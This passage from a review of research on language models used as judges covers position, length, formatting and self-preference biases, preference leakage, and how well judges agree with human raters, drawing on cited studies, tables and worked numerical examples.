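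Some of those flips look like noise rather than bias. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 11% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was clearly biased. When the article came first, it picked the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second on only 1%. When the article came last, it favoured the second summary. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

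The direction of the bias can therefore change with the prompt, and possibly with the task. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used another set of summaries, it chose the second position in 91% of the pairs where it picked the same position twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 795 such pairs, so some fairly recent models still have a strong position bias. Norman and colleagues also found large differences among 21 judges.

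Some high flip rates also come from how researchers read the verdict. To save money, they may take it from the probabilities of the judge's first word, before it writes anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have begun its answer with a verdict. Taking the verdict from the first word anyway produced flips on 90% of these pairs, compared with 48% when the judge finished its answer.

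Swapping the order gives both systems the favoured position once, so a constant advantage cancels out. Telling the judge to ignore the order is less reliable. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability for each option and write no explanation. The prompts told the models to ignore the order, but all eight had a position bias, which reached 24 points in one of them.

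Swapping the order of two answers identifies verdicts that are about as accurate as a coin toss, but many of the verdicts that stay the same are also wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct choices. The judges were right on 60% to 69% of pairs when the verdict stayed the same and on 47% to 51% when it flipped.

Soumik recommends against swapping the answer order on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Treating verdicts that changed with the order as ties lowered the accuracy of all five judges there by 1.5 to 11 points. The loss comes largely from counting every tie as an error. When a verdict flips, exactly one of the two orders gave the right answer, so half credit for a tie would give the same score as averaging both orders. A ranking that counts ties as half a win avoids this loss.

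Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, this change alone raised inconsistency in six of eight settings, mostly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The tie option worked better when the judge scored separate criteria and first wrote an analysis of each summary. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with scoring the criteria without either. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of comparisons a tie in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of those ties were justified, and a ranking based on so few decisive verdicts needs more questions.

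### Length and padding

The studies even disagree on the direction of length bias. They made answers longer in different ways:

| | How the answers differed in length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Systems wrote summaries of different lengths | The longer summary won 74% of comparisons |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one | 11% to 74% of correct verdicts became wrong |
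| Soumik | A model expanded answers from about 64 words to 178 without new facts | From a slight preference for short answers (−0.12) to a strong one for long answers (+0.44) |
| Lukassen and colleagues | A model padded one of the two answers | All five judges from 2026 punished padding |

The first row mixes length with content, because a longer summary may include more of the article. The tests in the other three rows isolate length better because they add words on purpose. In these tests, the age and type of the judge seem to matter most. GPT-3.5 Turbo and small models fine-tuned for judging did worst in Zhou and colleagues' test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate. Lukassen and colleagues also told their judges to ignore length, which may have reduced any preference for long answers.

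As a control, Soumik cut complete answers from about 485 words to 182, so that the longer version was better. All five judges chose the longer version at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time, but slightly preferred the shorter version when the extra words were filler, so it was responding to more than length.

This evidence suggests that padding no longer helps an answer with the newest judges and can even hurt it. Longer answers with more content still tend to win, and whether that is a bias depends on what the user wanted. Penalizing padding can also distort a ranking if it lowers a wordy system's score more than the padding warrants.

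Zarei and colleagues removed most of the length difference before judging. They set a target of 10% of the article's length and had each system revise its summary until the word count was within 10% of that target. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the system. After the revisions, the winning summary was on average about one word longer than the losing one, and the longer summary's win rate fell from 74% to 57%. A one-word difference is unlikely to sway a judge, so the remaining advantage probably comes from something correlated with length, such as which system wrote the summary.

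Repeatedly rewriting answers to control their length can change their content, and the ranking then measures how well systems write to a fixed length. That may be the wrong thing to measure for a chatbot whose users see answers of whatever length it produces.

### Formatting and tone

Soumik found that formatting affected the judges' choices far more than position did. He showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple way to add headings, bullet points and bold type. A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picked markdown. Averaged over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

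Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the judges overvalue formatting, but two people are a very small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time for maths but showed no preference for creative writing, so some of the apparent bias may be reasonable if structure helps more in some subjects than in others.

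JudgeBiasBench also shows a strong effect. Adding attractive formatting to the worse answer made 12% to 62% of correct verdicts wrong. The answers in its test pairs differ in quality, so formatting has to outweigh that difference to change a verdict, whereas Soumik's pairs differed only in formatting.

Emotional tone affected both the judges from 2026 and the typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. That drop probably overstates the bias, because both answers were correct and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily damage. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's choice and others almost none, which also suggests that some rewrites made the answer worse.

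### Rubrics, reasoning and training

A more detailed prompt helps some judges, but it can reduce one bias and increase another. Soumik found that a rubric with five criteria had little effect, changing agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the formatting bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49, so most of it remained. Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed the formatting bias.

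Combining the rubric, the reasoning and both answer orders worked best. Agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, although it hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But the combination also strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, where it went from −0.04 to +0.28. Soumik advises developers to convert all answers to the same format before judging, which removes formatting differences whatever the judge's preference.

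Developers who train their own judge can include examples in which the worse answer has the feature that biases the judge. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, the share of correct verdicts that the biases overturned fell from 27% to 11%. The same training without such examples reduced it only to 21%.

But the trained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77%) than on the originals (72%). An unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. In most of the tests the tempting feature is always on the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to penalize it. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81% if the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% if it was on the better one. Such a judge would score well on a test that puts the feature only on the worse answer, even though it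 would mark down any system that habitually cites sources.

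## Whether judges favour their own and related models' answers

The strongest available model is a common choice of judge, and it is often also one of the systems that developers want to rank. As judge, it then compares its own answers with its competitors'. It shows self-preference if it favours its own answers more than their quality warrants.

A judge's bias towards its own or related models' answers is harder to measure than position or length bias. Researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing the text, but changing which model wrote an answer means replacing the text, and the new text may be better or worse. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better 70% of the time. Studies of self-preference differ mainly in how they separate these two explanations, and much of the bias that early studies reported disappears under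 stricter designs.

### Comparing judges with people

Human ratings can help separate a judge's bias towards its own text from a real difference in quality. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defined self-preference as a judge scoring its own text higher than another text that human raters considered equally good. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference changed roughly linearly with it. They concluded that judges favour their own text partly because they recognize it.

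A judge can also favour its own answers without recognizing them. A discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example in which a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and a judge marks the answer, in effect by answering the question again and comparing the results. If the judge is the same model, the two answers will match more often, so it will mark more of them correct. The same would happen if a person sat an exam and later marked it.

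Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise which model had written each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but self-preference recovered when they removed the differences in style more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise their own answers at several levels of meaning. Another explanation, as in the exam example, is that without differences in style the judge can compare only the content, and it tends to agree with its own.

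In September 2026, the company behind Chatbot Arena published a newer comparison with people. It reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses (Arena, 2026). This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose them in 68%.

That gap is large, but self-preference may not explain all of it. Every judge might rate that model's answers higher than people do, perhaps because judges overvalue its formatting or notice errors that voters miss. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that counts factual accuracy as well as human preference, since votes alone do not show which answer is correct. A fairer test would compare a judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers.

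### Adjusting for quality and for the rating scale

Comparisons with people can also mislead because judges and people use rating scales differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticize earlier studies for ignoring this, and for confusing real differences in quality with bias. An invented example shows the problem with the scale:

| Author of the answers | Average score from people | Average score from the judge |
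|---|---|---|
| System A | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| System B | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| The judge itself | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The judge scores its own answers 0.3 points higher than its scores for A and B would predict, even though it exceeds people's scores by less for its own answers (0.7 points) than for A (2.5) or B (1.1). The gap shrinks for better answers because the judge uses only the upper part of the scale. From A to B, the judge's score rises by 0.3 points for each point that people's scores rise. On that pattern its own answers should get 8.4, but it gives them 8.7.

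Spiliopoulou and colleagues built a statistical framework for this kind of adjustment, using a third party's ratings to measure quality. The judge's higher score for its own answers looks like bias if the third party overlooks something good about them, and real bias goes undetected if the third party shares it. The average bonus a judge gives its own answers also does not show how often it reached a wrong verdict.

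### Questions with a correct answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for raters by using tasks with answer keys: maths problems from MATH500, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks from MBPP+. Their judges were eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, in both orders, and could declare a tie.

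The main analysis covers only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. The judge's preference for its own answer was legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

Models that did better on the tasks picked their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), but this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 97% of the time. On the other two tests, the answers that the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred as their own were correct 81% to 89% of the time. Better models were also more accurate judges.

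Self-preference is a problem on the questions that a strong model gets wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other answer was correct, it still picked its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. This rate tended to rise with a model's ability on both tests, though the trend was weaker on programming tasks. Chen and colleagues contrast the two figures with the model's overall rates of picking itself, 55% and 52%. This is somewhat misleading, because the overall rates include questions on which both answers were right and a tie was the sensible verdict.

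A judge can be right in 97% of the cases where it prefers its own answer and still prefer its own answer in most of the cases where the other system is correct. For example, a judge and a much weaker rival might answer 200 questions on which only one of them is correct, the judge on 192 and the rival on 8. If the judge prefers its own answer on all 192 and on 7 of the other 8, it is right in 96.5% of the cases where it prefers itself, and the 7 errors do not change which system ranks higher.

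If the rival were equally good, with each model correct on 100 of the 200, a judge with the same error rates would award itself about 187 wins instead of 100. Real error rates may change when the rival is stronger, but self-preference matters most between closely matched systems.

### Wrong answers from other models

A judge that could not solve a problem may be bad at judging any answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control when they repeated four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng.

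The control works as follows. The researchers take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the rival's, and measure the probability again. Only the difference between the two counts as self-preference. Some of the results were:

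| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21% | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 19% | −13 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own worse answers, but the largest difference from the control.

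The GPT-4 result casts doubt on the early work on self-recognition. On two collections of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summary than for another model's. These results are not conclusive, because GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were worse, and each result rests on 59 to 173 examples. Strong models also make few mistakes to study, and the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 mistakes.

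Two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways, so a judge might prefer its own because the mistake is more plausible rather than because it wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same incorrect answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

The control also casts doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and fell further with models trained for long reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control to step-by-step reasoning, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in Qwen models and on MMLU.

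### Why a judge can favour itself without self-preference

A judge that passes this control can still rank itself too high. Suppose model X judges its own answers against model Y's. Each model gets 80 of 100 questions right, but they fail on different questions. On the 20 that only X answered correctly, the judge picks X 18 times. On the 20 that only Y answered correctly, the judge can't reliably tell which answer is right and picks X 10 times. X therefore wins 28 of these 40 comparisons, although the two models are equally accurate.

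The control would show no self-preference here, because the judge would be just as likely to vote for X's wrong answers if another model had written them. The judge bias still differs between the two systems, since X is wrong on every question that the judge cannot solve and Y is right on all of them. Dorner and colleagues' first proposition describes an extreme case, in which a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own.

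The best remedy still depends on the cause. Disguising which model wrote an answer can help only if the judge responds to authorship or style. If the judge repeats its own mistakes, giving it a reference answer should help more, because it no longer has to rely on its own solution.

### Pairs of equal quality

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, mostly requests for texts, information or explanations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

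Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted a vote for a model's own answer only if the model picked it both times. A judge that often changes its verdict when the order is swapped will have few such votes, so the researchers subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge picked a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

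Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, consistently choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% (a bias of +0.31). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them in only 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42% (−0.23). Developers therefore cannot assume that a judge will favour itself, or correct for self-preference by making the same deduction for every judge.

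The first of the method's two weaknesses is its definition of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the threshold. Averaging their scores removes some of this noise, but many of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the classification on 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonable given that the researchers chose difficult cases.

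The second weakness is the baseline. Yang and colleagues write that subtracting it removes general preferences for style or length. But the baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. Each consistent verdict therefore counts as a win for one target and a loss for the other, whichever style the judge prefers, so the baseline measures the judge's consistency rather than its preferences. If a judge favours long answers and also writes long answers, the method still counts its preference for length as self-preference.

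### Whether stronger judges are more biased

Yang and colleagues' results show no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, although they state in their introduction that stronger models often have larger self-preference. They tested whether each model could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, and thirteen of the twenty models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08 and three were near neutral. The average bias was about +0.03 for the thirteen and close to zero for the other seven.

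This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that stronger models are more likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar trend even with their control. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended prompts that Yang and colleagues also drew on, the excess was around zero for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. The difference between open-ended and checkable tasks therefore cannot fully explain the apparent conflict.

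Part of the explanation may be that a very weak judge cannot have much of a preference. The two smallest Qwen models voted for their own worse answers about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Judges that are better at telling answers apart can more consistently favour either their own answers or those of other models. Yang and colleagues' data fit this idea. Ignoring direction, the bias averages 0.13 for the thirteen more capable judges and 0.08 for the other seven. Their three Llama models show the same pattern, with biases of about 0 at 3 billion parameters, −0.06 at 8 billion and −0.15 at 70 billion. Twenty models are too few to be sure, especially as the method mixes self-preference with preferences for style.

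The choice of models also matters, because differences in training between developers could easily hide an effect of size. Chen and colleagues mostly compared sizes within three families, while Yang and colleagues compared models from many developers. Testing one set of models of increasing capability on both kinds of task, with Roytburg and colleagues' control, would show which explanation is right.

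A stronger judge can have a higher rate of harmful self-preference and still give fewer wrong verdicts, because it loses fewer questions to its rivals. For example, a weak judge that loses 40 questions to a rival and picks its own answer on half of them gets 20 undeserved wins, while a stronger judge that loses 8 and picks its own answer on 7 gets only 7. This advantage shrinks when the rivals also improve, since the judge then loses more questions to them.

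Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge pick a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and taking the majority result. In four models with high self-preference, this lowered the bias by 31.5% on average. More than half the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes raised the bias slightly, which adds to the doubts about that remedy. The simplest precaution is to exclude every verdict a judge gives on its own answers.

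### Related models and preference leakage

Leaving out those verdicts does not remove a judge's preference for models in its own family, meaning models from the same developer, usually with similar training data and methods. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count this as a form of self-preference. They warn that such biases can hold back model development, especially when models help to improve themselves.

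Judges' preference for their own and related models' answers can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognizing the author's character when the author came from their own family. These results cover only stories. Related models may favour one another more on factual questions because they make the same mistakes, although unrelated models also share many wrong answers.

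A system can also become related to a judge through its training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related model later acts as judge, it may favour the student because the student has learned its style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) confirmed this bias across several models and benchmarks. They call it preference leakage and conclude that it is harder to detect than previously known biases.

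A student model can have a different name and developer from its teacher, and its developer may not disclose which model wrote the training data. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on answers from GPT-4o and then compares it with a competitor, using another OpenAI model as judge. This would not look like self-evaluation, but the judge may favour the company's chatbot because it resembles GPT-4o. If the chatbot drops in the ranking when an unrelated model judges the same answers, this bias is a possible explanation. The drop doesn't prove it, because the two judges may differ in other ways and the chatbot may really have learned to write better answers.

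### A judge inside the system it grades

A system can also benefit from a judge's errors even if it doesn't resemble the judge. Many systems use a judge to choose the best of several answers, and others revise an answer until a judge approves it. Arena reported in November 2026 that a judge which tests applications by using them improved both evaluation and the generation of new applications. A good judge can improve a system this way, but if the same judge also grades the finished system, it will overestimate the improvement.

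Suppose a system writes eight answers to each question and submits the one the judge scores highest. The answers' true quality averages 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's errors have the same standard deviation, are independent of quality, and recur when the judge sees the same answer again. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, the selected answers will score about 8.0 on average, but their true quality will average only about 7.0. Half of the apparent gain comes from choosing answers that the judge overrates.

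A competitor that writes a single answer with an average true quality of 7.5 would get 7.5 from the same judge and rank second, although it is better. A judge with unrelated errors would give the first system 7.0 and rank the two correctly. A judge that shares some of the first judge's errors would score the first system between 7.0 and 8.0, so switching to another model from the same family may not be enough to correct the ranking.

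If a developer tries dozens of prompts while building a system and keeps those that a judge scores highest, some will score well because they exploit the judge's errors. A final comparison therefore needs human raters, an answer key or a judge that played no part in building any of the systems.

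## How often judges agree with human raters on single answers

A judge with none of the biases described so far could still disagree with people. Agreement on single answers ranges from almost perfect to worse than chance, depending on the task, the measure and how well people agree with one another.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert votes), JudgeBench (350 pairs with a known correct choice) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer).

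| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains less than half of this gap. If chance produced a third of the matches, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and even if it produced half, kappa would be 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from the excluded ties.

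The best judges' kappas with these votes are about 0.5, barely higher than GPT-4's in 2023, despite three years of better models. There was little room for improvement because people often disagreed with one another too.

This also makes MT-Bench a poor test for choosing a judge. All 21 judges fall within 0.135 of one another on kappa, so adjacent judges in the ranking differ by about 0.007 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, chance can easily shift one judge's kappa by 0.015. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

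Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. The same models may do better in normal use, especially on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

### Why raw agreement, correlation and kappa disagree

A different judge can come out best on each of three common measures. Suppose people mark 100 answers out of 5, giving 80 good answers a 4 and 20 poor ones a 2. Judge A gives every answer a 4. Judge B gives every answer one mark less than people did. Judge C also gives only 4s and 2s, but it gives 20 of the good answers a 2 and four of the poor ones a 4.

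| | Raw agreement | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | undefined | 0 |
| Judge B | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Judge C | 76% | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Judge A has the highest raw agreement even though it cannot tell good answers from poor ones. Judge B has a perfect correlation because its constant harshness doesn't affect correlation. Judge C has the highest kappa because only it often gives the right mark for reasons other than luck.

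Judge B would be useless for deciding which answers reach a pass mark of 4, but it would rank systems correctly because it lowers all their scores equally. But a high correlation does not guarantee a correct ranking. Researchers usually calculate it over the answers of all systems together, so it does not show whether the judge's errors favour one system.

The ranking of real judges also depends on the measure of agreement. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth of 21 in raw agreement but thirteenth in kappa, probably because it called ties on different pairs than people did. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) found similar changes in rank between correlation and kappa. They had 54 models and three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and mark each as wrong, partly right or right.

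Judges first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average mark, and 36 did. The second test compared each judge's average kappa with the three annotators to the annotators' kappa with one another, which was 0.80. A judge passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human figure, and 27 judges did. GPT-4o mini passed the correlation test at 0.804 and had a kappa of 0.709. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed the correlation test at 0.778 but had a higher kappa of 0.719.

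The count of 27 passing judges is less certain than it looks, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators and the benchmark in the published results varies with the judge being tested. For example, Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. The count also depends on the cut-off. If it were half a standard deviation, 18 judges would have passed, and if it were 1.96, 33 would have.

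Four judges agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 against 0.801. A judge gains that much simply by siding with the majority when annotators are split. Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that divide human annotators.

Raw agreement can mislead even when people almost always agree with each other. In an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, on short answers to 400 trivia questions. Individual people matched the majority 98.5% of the time. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement gave a system a total score more than 10 points from the human score. Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure much like kappa, was a better guide, and judges with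 a pi above 0.80 were within 5 points. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a Scott's pi of only 0.59.

### Chat, summaries and translation

The broadest survey of tasks is JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to the similarly named JudgeBench. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled it from 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and had eleven models follow the raters' original instructions where these were available. For some datasets they also estimated a human ceiling, meaning how well a single rater agrees with the raters' combined verdict. GPT-4o, the best judge on average, scored as follows:

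| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of replies in casual conversation (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
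| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Low agreement between judges and human raters has two causes. People disagree with each other about the safety of conversations, so no judge could score highly on that task. They agree fairly well about translations and casual conversation, so low agreement on those tasks is due to the judge.

Agreement also varied within a single kind of task. On LLMBar, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 for ordinary pairs of answers and 0.58 for pairs designed to mislead. On the SummEval summaries, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.35, while the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.54, so the best judge for chat may not be the best for summaries. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably improve agreement.

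Some models refused to rate unsafe or medical content, and the researchers replaced unusable replies with random labels. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but cannot explain GPT-4o's negative kappa, which means that the model disagreed with people more often than chance would predict.

All the judges agreed more with human raters on text written by humans than on text written by models. Judges that rank systems rate only model-written text. However, the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the model-written text may just have been harder to rate. The judges were also from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

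### Dietetics, psychology and law

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with experts 64% to 68% of the time. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

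| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The quoted figure is for the better of two prompts. Random guessing would reach about 50%. With only 25 verdicts, changing one changes agreement by four points, which is the whole effect of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert. The margin of error on 68% is about plus or minus 18 points, so these numbers alone do not prove that GPT-4 agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

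The written explanations show that experts rejected answers that were inaccurate or could do harm, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and that GPT-4 often overlooked these problems. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a client. A judge with these tendencies would favour systems that write long, thorough answers, whatever its overall agreement rate.

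*NormasTCU* (2026) reports a larger gap in legal search. People and language-model judges graded how relevant Brazilian legal texts were to a query. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.55 to 0.73 between people, 0.32 to 0.53 between judges and people, and 0.63 to 0.91 between judges. Some of the agreement between judges means little, because the six judges were three models with two prompts each, and the highest value is for GPT-5 mini compared with itself.

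### Consistency without validity

Verdicts are consistent when a judge repeats them or when several judges agree on them. They are valid when they measure what they should, which here is the quality people see in an answer. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts give the developer no information about quality.

How reliably a judge repeats its own verdicts does not indicate whether it has a position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge (0.992 on Krippendorff's alpha), but its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 points away from an even split. Swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B (0.977), but swapping the answers changed only 3.5% of its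 MT-Bench verdicts.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges on 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score out of 100 in all three runs for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. Nine people rated every answer, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, so noise in the human scores can't explain the judges' low correlations. Llama 3 8B, the more consistent judge, overrated the answers by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen2.5 7B. Larger judges and better answers could give different results.

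Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language-model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how completely each analysis covered four steps of legal reasoning, compared with the court's judgment.

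On this question, agreement among the judges had an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 among the students. The judges' correlations with the students' average were 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but cannot replace human evaluation. The judges seem to share a view of good legal reasoning that the students do not hold.

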